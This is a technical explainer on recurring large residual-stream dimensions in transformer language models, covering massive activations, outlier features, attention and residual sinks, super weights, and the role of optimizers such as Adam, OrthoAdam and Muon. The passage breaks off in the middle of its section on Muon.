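# Recurring high-magnitude residual dimensions in transformer language models: what they are and what they indicate

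## What does it mean for the same dimensions to top every prompt's list?

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. For each token, it computes a long vector of numbers and revises it layer by layer. To study what a model has computed at a given layer, researchers record these vectors for many prompts and look at the largest entries. In many models, the same few entries are the largest for every prompt. Prompts about chemistry and divorce law, for example, have their largest values in the same two or three entries, and those values are often nearly the same for both prompts.

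In several well-studied cases, a dimension that tops every prompt's list works more like a constant in the model's arithmetic than a record of what the prompt is about. Its value is large at only one or two token positions and hardly changes from prompt to prompt. Despite its size, such a dimension does not hold the most important things the model represents. In other cases the value does vary with the text, and telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the model produces the value.

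### How a transformer produces the numbers

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 items for Llama 2, about 152,000 for Qwen3). Some tokenizers can also put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every prompt. The model then looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Each numbered coordinate is called a *dimension*, or a *channel* in some papers.

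From there the vector passes through a stack of blocks, 64 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Attention blocks and feed-forward blocks alternate, and one of each makes up a layer. No block replaces the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it:

new vector = old vector + block(normalized old vector)

At any depth, a token's vector is its embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream* and describes each block as "reading" from it through one linear projection and "writing" to it through another. This additive structure explains some of the repetition between layers. If an early block adds 2,000 to one dimension, the 2,000 stays there until a later block adds roughly −2,000, so the same dimension will top the list at layers 5, 15 and 25.

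An attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens in the prompt. A causal mask sets the weights of later tokens to zero so that the model can't use the next token while learning to predict it. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and nothing later in the prompt can change its vector at any layer. If the tokenizer puts the same beginning-of-sequence token in front of every prompt, the first token's vector at a given layer is identical across prompts, so its largest dimensions are necessarily the same.

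A feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It projects the vector onto a larger set of intermediate units, typically three or four times the number of dimensions, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back.

Before any block reads the vector, *normalization* rescales it. The Llama models use a version called RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it without its learned scale factors as

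RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where h is the token's vector, d the number of dimensions and ‖h‖ the vector's length. No entry of the result can exceed √d, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B. A raw value of 2,000 in the residual stream thus never reaches a block as 2,000, and anyone who ranks raw values is ranking numbers that the blocks receive only after this rescaling.

After the last block, the model normalizes the residual vector once more and multiplies it by an *unembedding* matrix, which gives one score for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

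### Dimensions and features

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the language of the text or whether a quotation is still open. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. A direction is a set of weights over all 4,096 dimensions, and the strength of the feature at a token is the weighted sum of that token's entries. The weights can be spread over thousands of dimensions, because blocks read the residual stream by taking weighted sums and can pick up such a direction as easily as a single coordinate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that, setting normalization aside, rotating the whole residual stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

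A model also has to represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store features as overlapping directions, with little interference because few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) begin *Toy Models of Superposition* by remarking that it would be very convenient if single neurons matched single interpretable features. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class both superposition and the idea of features as linear directions as hypotheses.

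Suppose a feature's direction has length one and spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, so that each of its weights is 1/64, or about 0.016. At strength 10, the feature moves each dimension by about 0.16, which is less than the typical magnitude of an entry in the middle of LLaMA2-7B (about 0.2). A ranking of single dimensions would therefore miss the feature, however much the model relied on it. Conversely, a dimension with a value in the thousands need not correspond to any property of the text.

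### The recording, and what it shows in LLaMA2-7B

Each layer produces an array of activations indexed by prompt, token and dimension. In one example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, the test batch had 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and the model had 1,280 dimensions, which gives about 168 million values per layer. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions had at least one value above 6 in magnitude.

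Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the best-known plot of such an array in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and plotted the residual stream at a middle layer, which held about 40,000 numbers per sentence. At most four of these stood out. In one case the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The hundredth-largest was about 11, and the median was 0.2.

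All four outsized values lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, whatever the sentence. Two belong to the first token and two to the first full stop or line break, so a text with neither mark has only two large values. The team found large values in the same places across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. They named such values *massive activations*, with a working definition of a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state (the vectors of all tokens at one layer).

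The numbers 1415 and 2533 are specific to this model. The corresponding dimensions are 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. Mistral-7B also has its massive activations in dimension 2070, which Sun, Chen and colleagues take as a hint that the developer of both models built Mixtral from Mistral-7B. Instruction fine-tuning mostly preserves the positions and values of massive activations, so a chat model tends to have the same top dimensions as its base model.

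### Choices behind a list of top dimensions

Turning the array into a list requires choosing a layer and a way to reduce each dimension's many thousands of values to one number, and either choice can change the list.

Depth is the easiest factor to overlook. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, so a recording from layer 1 would miss them. They stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink.

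The choice of tokens matters at least as much. Researchers often record only the last token of each prompt, because that is where the model predicts the next one. In LLaMA2-7B, this leaves out the first token, which has the two largest values. But if every prompt is a single sentence ending in a full stop, the last token is also the first full stop, and dimensions 1415 and 2533 reappear in the list.

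Token selection may also explain why two studies disagree about Llama 3 8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find massive activations in it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words and their inflections, reports maximum values of only 30 to 40, in the final layers, for what appears to be the same model. Leaving the first token out of the recording would be enough to produce that gap, though the studies may differ in other ways too.

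The largest activations by magnitude can be negative. Averaged over 100 sequences, the top two are 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B, and −1,278 and −788 in LLaMA2-13B. Someone who sorted the signed values from highest to lowest would probably miss both of the 13B model's dimensions.

The last choice is which statistic to rank dimensions by. Suppose dimension A has the value 2,600 at the first token and 0.2 at every other token, roughly as in LLaMA2-7B, and a hypothetical dimension B has the value 8 at every token.

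| Statistic | Dimension A | Dimension B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2,600 | 8 | A |
| Mean over a 10-token prompt | 260 | 8 | A |
| Mean over a 4,096-token prompt | 0.83 | 8 | B |
| Median over tokens | 0.2 | 8 | B |
| Share of tokens above 6, in 4,096 | 0.02% | 100% | B |

The two rows for the mean differ only in prompt length, so a mean that pools short and long prompts partly measures their length.

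Published work uses most of these statistics. *Model Internal Sleuthing* computes a maximum, a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) takes the median over a dataset, which picks out dimensions like B. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports the percentage of queries for which a dimension is active, meaning that its value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. There is no reason to expect the same entries on lists from these papers, even though they may all look like lists of "the largest dimensions".

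### The pattern in later models

Newer models behave much like LLaMA2-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary in first position and checked whether massive activations appeared. They appeared for 127,956 of 128,256 tokens in Llama 3 8B and for 151,830 of 151,936 in Qwen3 8B. The few exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Tokens that produce massive activations in first position rarely do so later in a text.

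These results rule out the trivial explanation that every prompt begins with the same special token. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also rule it out in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, using Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-sequence token. They gave the model inputs from several tasks. Once the massive activations had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for all inputs and kept that direction through the following layers. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B meaningless sequences of five random tokens in mixed languages. The first token still produced massive activations, which reach about 400 in this small model. In these models, the top of the list seems to depend very little on what the prompt is about.

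### What the list leaves open

A list of top dimensions does not show which tokens have the large values. In LLaMA2-7B, the values are large at one or two tokens per text. In GPT-2 small, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) describes two outlier dimensions, one positive and one negative, that are visible across the tokens of a sequence and from block to block. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports large values in the representation of every token for the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. A ranking by maximum would put all of these dimensions at the top despite this difference.

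The list also doesn't show whether a dimension's value varies with the prompt. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation across sequences of 141, or about 5.5 per cent of the mean. But a dimension can appear often and still help distinguish prompts. *Embracing Anisotropy* finds some dimensions whose frequency of activation differs by more than 30 per cent between high school mathematics and biology questions.

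Even where a value varies, the model may not use the variation. Later blocks could give that dimension almost no weight, or they could depend on its being large but be insensitive to small changes around its usual level. To find out, researchers have to change the value while the model runs and measure the effect on its predictions, because recording more prompts won't show whether the variation is used. The change also has to fit the question. Conjecture notes that setting GPT-2's outliers to zero has a large effect on the loss (the model's prediction error). That is good evidence that the model needs the values to be there, but a model that needed only a constant would show the same effect.

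## Is this one phenomenon or several?

Since 2021, researchers have described recurring large dimensions under at least six names: rogue dimensions, outlier features, massive activations, last-layer outlier dimensions, dimension-level outliers and residual sinks. Each name has its own criterion, and two criteria can select entirely different dimensions in the same model. The evidence favors at least two phenomena, one where a dimension has an extreme value at a few tokens and another where it has a fairly large value at most tokens. Some models have only the second pattern, and in others a single dimension shows both.

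### The definitions in use

The criterion for massive activations (a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median) applies to single values, so a dimension can meet it at one token and not at the next. Sun, Chen and colleagues call their definition loose, and how much this matters depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, the second-largest magnitude is 781 and the third is 51, so any cut-off between 51 and 781 selects the same two values. In Mixtral-8x7B, the magnitudes fall more gradually, from 7,100 through 1,015 and 303 to 183 for the tenth-largest, which is above 100 but only about 600 times the median.

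The affected tokens also differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, they also occur at punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

An attention sink is a token, not a dimension. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all L tokens of a text is more than τ times the average over tokens. It gives 1,000 as an example of τ. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average is always 1. With τ at 1,000, a sink must therefore receive more than 1,000/L of all attention, or about 24 per cent in a text of 4,096 tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't contain a sink at this threshold.

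A widely used threshold for whole dimensions comes from work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, multiplied matrices in 8-bit integers, which have 127 steps on each side of zero. If a token's vector contains one value of 60, each step has to cover about 0.47, and everything below about 0.24 rounds to zero. They count a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent of tokens or more. (Their term is "outlier feature", where "feature" just means a dimension.)

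The team chose these thresholds empirically, not from a theory of what the dimensions are. They chose 6.0 because the 8-bit model stopped losing accuracy once they kept every dimension above that level in 16-bit precision. They set the other two thresholds so that exactly one dimension would qualify in their smallest model (125 million parameters). In their models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers appear in every layer and at about 75 per cent of tokens.

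The thresholds don't carry over well to other models. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, found no outlier dimensions by this criterion in any of their 6-billion-parameter models. When they lowered the cut-off to 4.2, one dimension qualified in their smallest model, but most of the variants they tested still had none.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* uses a relative threshold instead. The team recorded one layer's activations for 50,000 text fragments and pooled the magnitudes of all dimensions. A dimension counts as an outlier if its magnitude is in the top 1 per cent of this pool for at least half of the fragments. At most 2 per cent of a layer's dimensions can therefore qualify, or about 100 in a model with 5,120. The last layers of the eight models in the study had between 4 outlier dimensions (OPT-13B)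 and 38 (Qwen-14B).

The paper reports that no activations in the last layer meet a criterion for massive activations. But the recordings cover only the last token of each 100-word fragment, so they would not include massive activations that occur only at the first token.

Rogue dimensions have no fixed cut-off. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, define them by their share of the cosine similarity between tokens, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors u and v, dimension i contributes

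uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and they averaged this over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. A high average requires a dimension to be large in most vectors. A value that is large only at the first token hardly affects it, because with 128-token inputs only about one random pair in 16,000 consists of two first tokens. In the four models they tested (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), between one and five dimensions dominate. Dimension 667 in the last layer of XLNet has a mean of 180, while the other dimensions have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. Rogue dimensions also vary far more than other dimensions do.

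Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, are interested in dimensions that vary little compared with their mean. They score a whole layer by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ holds the mean of each dimension and σ its standard deviation, both taken after normalizing each token's vector. GPT-2 scores below 1 and AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, about 15. By their account no dimension dominates in GPT-2, although Timkey and van Schijndel find three that dominate cosine similarity in its final layer. The two claims are compatible, since high variance keeps γ low and the papers may also have looked at different layers.

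The labels can also be misleading. Simon and colleagues classify both massive activations and the outliers found by Dettmers and colleagues as "token-level", in contrast to their own "dimension-level" outliers. But the outliers found by Dettmers and colleagues are large at 75 per cent of tokens, which seems closer to the dimension-level kind.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "residual sinks" in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* to mean a few fixed dimensions that have large activations for most tokens. They set no threshold and rank dimensions by average magnitude over all tokens, layers and inputs.

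### The overlap test on LLaMA2

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations are the same as the outliers reported in 2022. They applied the thresholds from *LLM.int8()* to two LLaMA2 models and required each dimension to pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. Ten dimensions passed in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them was a massive-activation dimension, which are 1415 and 2533 in the 7B model and 2100 and 4743 in the 13B model.

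This result follows partly from arithmetic, because two tokens out of 4,096 are only 0.05 per cent, and massive activations alone could not bring dimension 1415 up to the required 6 per cent. The dimension would also have needed to exceed 6.0 at more than 240 other tokens, and in the test it did not do so in enough layers.

On prompts of 16 tokens or fewer, however, dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B would probably both count as outliers under the same criterion. A single token makes up more than 6 per cent of such a prompt, and the model's massive activations last through most of its layers.

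The counts of 10 and 25 aren't directly comparable with those in *LLM.int8()*, which reports at most seven dimensions for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention and feed-forward projections, and most current models normalize those inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues generally measured the raw residual stream, where a magnitude of 6.0 isn't equivalent to 6.0 in a normalized input.

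The two groups of dimensions can also overlap. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues find values above 1,000 at the first token in dimensions 1806 and 1423. Dimension 1423 also has large values at most other tokens.

Better evidence for separate phenomena comes from models that have residual sinks but no massive activations. The attention blocks of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, include learned sinks, so no real token has to serve as an attention sink. Its real tokens show no massive activations, but residual sinks remain. Qwen3-Next has a gate that can scale down the output of its attention blocks. The model's largest residual value is only 38.5, but dimension 1572 still exceeds all others across tokens.

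These models differ in many other ways, so Qiu and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models under matched conditions. In one, they replaced standard attention with linear attention, which does not force a token's attention weights to sum to 1. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 510. They report that the massive activations disappeared while the residual sinks stayed. They presumably based this judgment more on which tokens have the large values than on the 2024 threshold of 100, since 510 is still above it.

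Qiu and colleagues give attention sinks and residual sinks the same explanation, arguing that both rescale the rest of the computation through normalization. This could be true even though the two can occur separately.

### How depth changes the list

The massive activations of LLaMA2-13B start at layer 4 and, like those of the 7B model, fade near the end. Last-layer outlier dimensions follow almost the opposite pattern. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* finds that most of them are not outliers in earlier layers. In all eight of its models except Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, the last layer has many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it.

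If one person records a model at layer 16 and another records it at layer 32, their lists may therefore share hardly any dimensions, and both lists can be correct. Pooling over layers doesn't solve this. In a 32-layer model, the *LLM.int8()* criterion requires a dimension to be large in at least eight layers, which excludes any dimension that becomes large only near the output. Averaging over layers has a similar effect, because a dimension with a magnitude of 30 in the final layer and near zero in all the others has an average below 1.

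### Sorting the cases

The table sorts recurring dimensions by how many tokens they are large at and by whether their values change with the text. It also shows where each kind would appear in a pooled ranking, which orders dimensions by a statistic taken over many prompts and tokens.

| Pattern | Examples | Place in a pooled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Large at a few tokens, nearly constant there | 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B; 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B | Top by maximum; high by mean if prompts are short; ordinary by median; absent if the recording leaves out those tokens |
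| Large at most tokens, nearly constant | Probably 1572 in Qwen3-Next | High by mean and median at any prompt length; lower by standard deviation |
| Large, and varying with position, token frequency or content | 667 in XLNet; some last-layer outlier dimensions | High by standard deviation; usually high by mean too, with values that differ between tokens or prompts |

The standard deviation is of limited use here because a dimension can have a large one without varying between prompts. Suppose a dimension has the value 2,600 at the first token of every 4,096-token prompt and zero everywhere else. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 41. A dimension that switched between −30 and 30 with the subject of the text would have a standard deviation of only 30, although a researcher could learn much more about the prompt from it. Comparing prompts at a fixed token position avoids this problem,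 since the first dimension's standard deviation is then zero.

Some dimensions fit between the rows. Last-layer outlier dimensions behave much like constants, but many of them correlate with how common the predicted token is. The rogue dimensions of Timkey and van Schijndel often take distinctive values at position 0 or at full stops. If that accounts for most of a dimension's variation, the dimension is nearly constant except at a few tokens. The dimensions that seem most likely to vary with content are those in *Embracing Anisotropy* that are active at different rates for different school subjects.

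### Persistent dimensions in the weights

Some dimensions stand out in a model's weights, which can be examined without running a prompt. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examines the four matrices of each attention block: the query, key and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, and the output matrix, which writes to it. For each matrix, the paper computes the length of the column (or row, for the output matrix) that corresponds to each residual dimension, and flags the dimension if that length is more than four standard deviations above the mean. It calls a dimension persistent if it is flagged in the same type of matrix in at least three layers.

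LLaMA2-7B has 54 persistent dimensions out of 4,096, and LLaMA-3-8B has 164. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in dimensions 2533 and 1415. Dimension 2533 is one of the 54 and stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, in 12 key matrices and in 13 output matrices. Dimension 1415 is not among the three that the paper lists as most prominent for this model. Dimension 1512, which is not a massive-activation dimension, stands out in all 32 output matrices and rarely elsewhere.

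A randomly chosen dimension would have a 1.3 per cent chance of being among the 54, so the match at 2533 is probably not a coincidence. But it is only one match, and the study measured no activations. A large column in a query matrix also doesn't prove that the block relies heavily on that dimension, because normalization first multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. In one of their models, Qiu and colleagues found a residual sink at dimension 304 whose learned scale fell as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most dimensions.

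The closest match between a weight and an activation is in the feed-forward blocks. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines outliers separately for activations, weights and attention scores, and finds all three at specific places in LLaMA2-7B. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives the location of this model's "super weight", a single weight whose removal can ruin the model's predictions. This weight connects intermediate unit 7890 of an early feed-forward block to residual dimension 2533. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), unit 7890 becomes extremely active at the first token and passes its output to only a few dimensions, including 2533.

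Outside such single cases, the evidence is statistical. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* looked for unusually large entries in the last-layer weights of Pythia-12B and counted how many fell on the model's 36 outlier dimensions. These dimensions held 25 of the 43 large entries in the second strongest component of the feed-forward output matrix, and 16 of the 52 in the scale factors of the final normalization. Fewer than one would be expected by chance in either case. Llama-8B shows the pattern in the feed-forward matrix but not in the normalization.

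*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) claims a more general coupling, but on weaker evidence. Its experiment ran 100 prompts through Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and compared the largest activations in each feed-forward block with the average. The mean ratio was between 5 and 10 in most layers and about 50 in two layers. But the experiment selected positions for their high activations, so we would expect large ratios whether or not the super weights were in the same places.

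An unusual weight may also be only part of the cause of an unusual activation. The tensor-decomposition study rebuilt the feed-forward matrix of LLaMA2-7B from its strongest components, adding more step by step. Restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to bring back the activation outliers.

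## Why does the size sit in single coordinates?

Unusual weights in an early feed-forward block help explain how a very large value gets into dimension 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, but not why those weights write to a single coordinate rather than to a direction spread over all 4,096. The main suspected cause is the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's update separately and therefore treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. There is good evidence that this rescaling helps align large values with the axes, but it is probably not the only cause, and it doesn't explain why the values are so large.

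### The symmetry argument

Let W_read and W_write be the matrices through which a block reads the residual stream h and writes to it, and let R be a rotation, which changes the direction of vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. Now replace every W_read by W_read Rᵀ and every W_write, including the embedding table, by R W_write. The residual stream becomes Rh, and each block receives

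W_read Rᵀ · Rh = W_read h

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. This is what the block received before, so the model makes the same predictions with completely different numbers in its residual stream. RMSNorm without learned scale factors doesn't interfere, since it only divides by the vector's length.

A *privileged basis* is a coordinate system whose axes behave differently from random directions. The symmetry argument suggests the residual stream shouldn't have one. Training could produce any of infinitely many rotated versions of the same model, and very few of them have a large vector along a single axis.

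In LLaMA2-7B, a single dimension has a value of 2,557. If that magnitude lay along a random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions instead, a typical coordinate would be about 2,557/√4,096, or 40, in magnitude, and the largest would be around 150.

Even if the vector were spread out, the same dimensions would still top every prompt's list. The first token's vector is nearly the same for all prompts, and so is any rotated version of it, so the few dimensions that happened to receive 140 or 150 would come first every time. A fixed vector is therefore enough to explain the recurrence, and a privileged basis is needed only to explain why the size is concentrated in one or two coordinates.

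### The kurtosis test

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, wanted a measure of this concentration that didn't depend on a threshold. They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treat the entries x of one token's vector as a sample with mean μ and compute

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x − μ)²]²

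Without a privileged basis, the entries of a residual vector should have a kurtosis of 3, the same as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In that case every feature points in a random direction. One way to generate a random direction is to draw each entry independently from a Gaussian and rescale the vector to length one, so the entries look like a Gaussian sample. A token's vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian.

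If one entry is far larger than all the others, the kurtosis is close to the number of dimensions. LLaMA2-7B's two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, which would give the first token a kurtosis of about 2,500, assuming the other entries are negligible.

A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features stored along the axes could happen to have strengths that follow a Gaussian distribution.

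Elhage and colleagues applied the test to a 200-million-parameter model and found a distribution that was far from Gaussian. They then multiplied the recorded vectors by a fixed random rotation, and the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. A rotation keeps every vector's length and loses no information, so the heavy tails depended entirely on the coordinate system.

### Ruling out causes

The team first suspected their model's LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and gives each dimension its own learned scale. Both operations depend on the coordinate axes. To test this, they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one learned scale for all dimensions. It performed as well as the original, and the tails of its activations were as heavy or heavier.

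The team next tested floating-point precision as an explanation. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The team rotated the trained single-scale model by changing its weights in the way the symmetry argument describes. If the model relied on the axes for precision, the rotation should have made its predictions worse. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

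Precision could still have mattered during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. The team therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In one, every block used the same rotation, so all blocks shared a coordinate system that differed from that of the residual stream. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

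The heavy tails reappeared inside the blocks of the model with the shared rotation, once the vectors were back in the coordinates in which the blocks compute. The model with independent rotations had only small tails there, mostly in early layers. Outliers on this scale therefore seem to need many layers that write in the same coordinates and reinforce one another.

Adam was the strongest axis-dependent operation left. It changes each weight by

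−η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, η the learning rate and ε a small constant. Suppose a gradient of length 1 lies along one axis. In its first step, Adam changes that single weight by about η. If the same gradient is spread evenly over 100 weights, Adam changes each of them by about η, and the total step has length 10η. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, takes a step of length η in both cases.

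This shows that Adam's behavior depends on the axes, but not why large activations should end up on them. In the example, Adam takes the longer step in the spread-out direction. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion about Adam provisional and left open the possibility that an unidentified mechanism also contributes.

### Training without Adam's axes

A follow-up test is to train the same model with SGD, whose updates rotate with the coordinates. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run used momentum, a running average of past gradients, and took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

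*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model and introduces a new one, OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The update keeps Adam's adaptive scaling but no longer favors the axes in which the model stores its weights.

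| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (rescales each weight's update, as Adam does) | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is cleaner because the SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. With equal training and almost equal perplexity, kurtosis fell from 140 with Adam to the Gaussian value with OrthoAdam.

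All five models, though, also had a single learned normalization scale and used "softmax-1" in attention, a variant of softmax that lets a token's attention weights sum to less than 1. Without these architectural changes, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was much higher, at 323 with ordinary softmax and 381 with a separate normalization scale for each dimension. Adam's kurtosis with those per-dimension scales was 230, lower than OrthoAdam's.

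This needn't contradict the 2023 result that a single-scale normalization doesn't help under Adam. If Adam and the per-dimension scales can each create a privileged basis on their own, removing only one of them will not remove the outliers.

The dependence on softmax is harder to explain. Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis separately for the first token and for all later tokens, in longer runs with single-scale normalization:

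| Change | GPT-2 style, first token | GPT-2 style, other tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam removes most of the concentration at later tokens, and softmax-1 removes most of it at the first token. This fits the view that massive activations and dimensions that are large on most tokens are separate phenomena. In the Llama-style model, however, OrthoAdam has no effect without softmax-1, even at later tokens.

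Those results count against the view that Adam's coordinate system is solely responsible. Although the models had no per-dimension scales and OrthoAdam had removed the preference for the stored axes, the first token's vector still lay largely along a few of them. The 2023 experiments would probably have missed this because they averaged kurtosis over tokens. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, a kurtosis of 446 at the first token alone raises the average by less than 0.5.

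### Adam and normalization together

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, studied this question using optimizers that other researchers had developed for faster training. Shampoo and SOAP are *non-diagonal*, meaning that they rotate each weight matrix's gradient into coordinates learned from earlier gradients before rescaling it. SOAP runs AdamW in those rotated coordinates. OrthoAdam differs mainly in using a random, fixed rotation.

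Their kurtosis measure also differs in that they first take the root-mean-square of each dimension over many inputs, so a value of 1 means that all dimensions are equally large. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard LayerNorm, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered this measure from 61.4 to 5.1. The model kept its per-dimension scales, which suggests that these scales don't always bring the outliers back as they did with OrthoAdam.

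The team also found that kurtosis falls as Adam amplifies small gradients less. The constant ε in Adam's denominator limits this amplification. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

Changing the architecture can also remove most of the concentration under AdamW. The "Outlier Protected" block has no standard normalization layers. It scales down what it adds to the residual stream and limits the size of the attention scores in another way. At 7 billion parameters, with ordinary AdamW, its peak kurtosis stayed below 10 and its loss matched that of the standard model. The run covered only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than such a model would normally see, but the standard version developed extreme outliers in that time.

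He and colleagues conclude that the extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that rescale each weight separately. Their evidence supports this better than an explanation based on Adam alone, because changing either the normalization layers or the optimizer is enough to remove most of the effect in their models.

### Tests with Muon and other newer optimizers

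Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from Muon, an optimizer used for models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) distinguishes Muon from Adam by how each preconditions gradients, or rescales them before an update. Adam rescales each element separately, while Muon works on the whole gradient matrix. If the gradient's singular value decomposition is G = UΣVᵀ, Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient rotates this update in the same way, so Muon treats the coordinate axes like any other directions.

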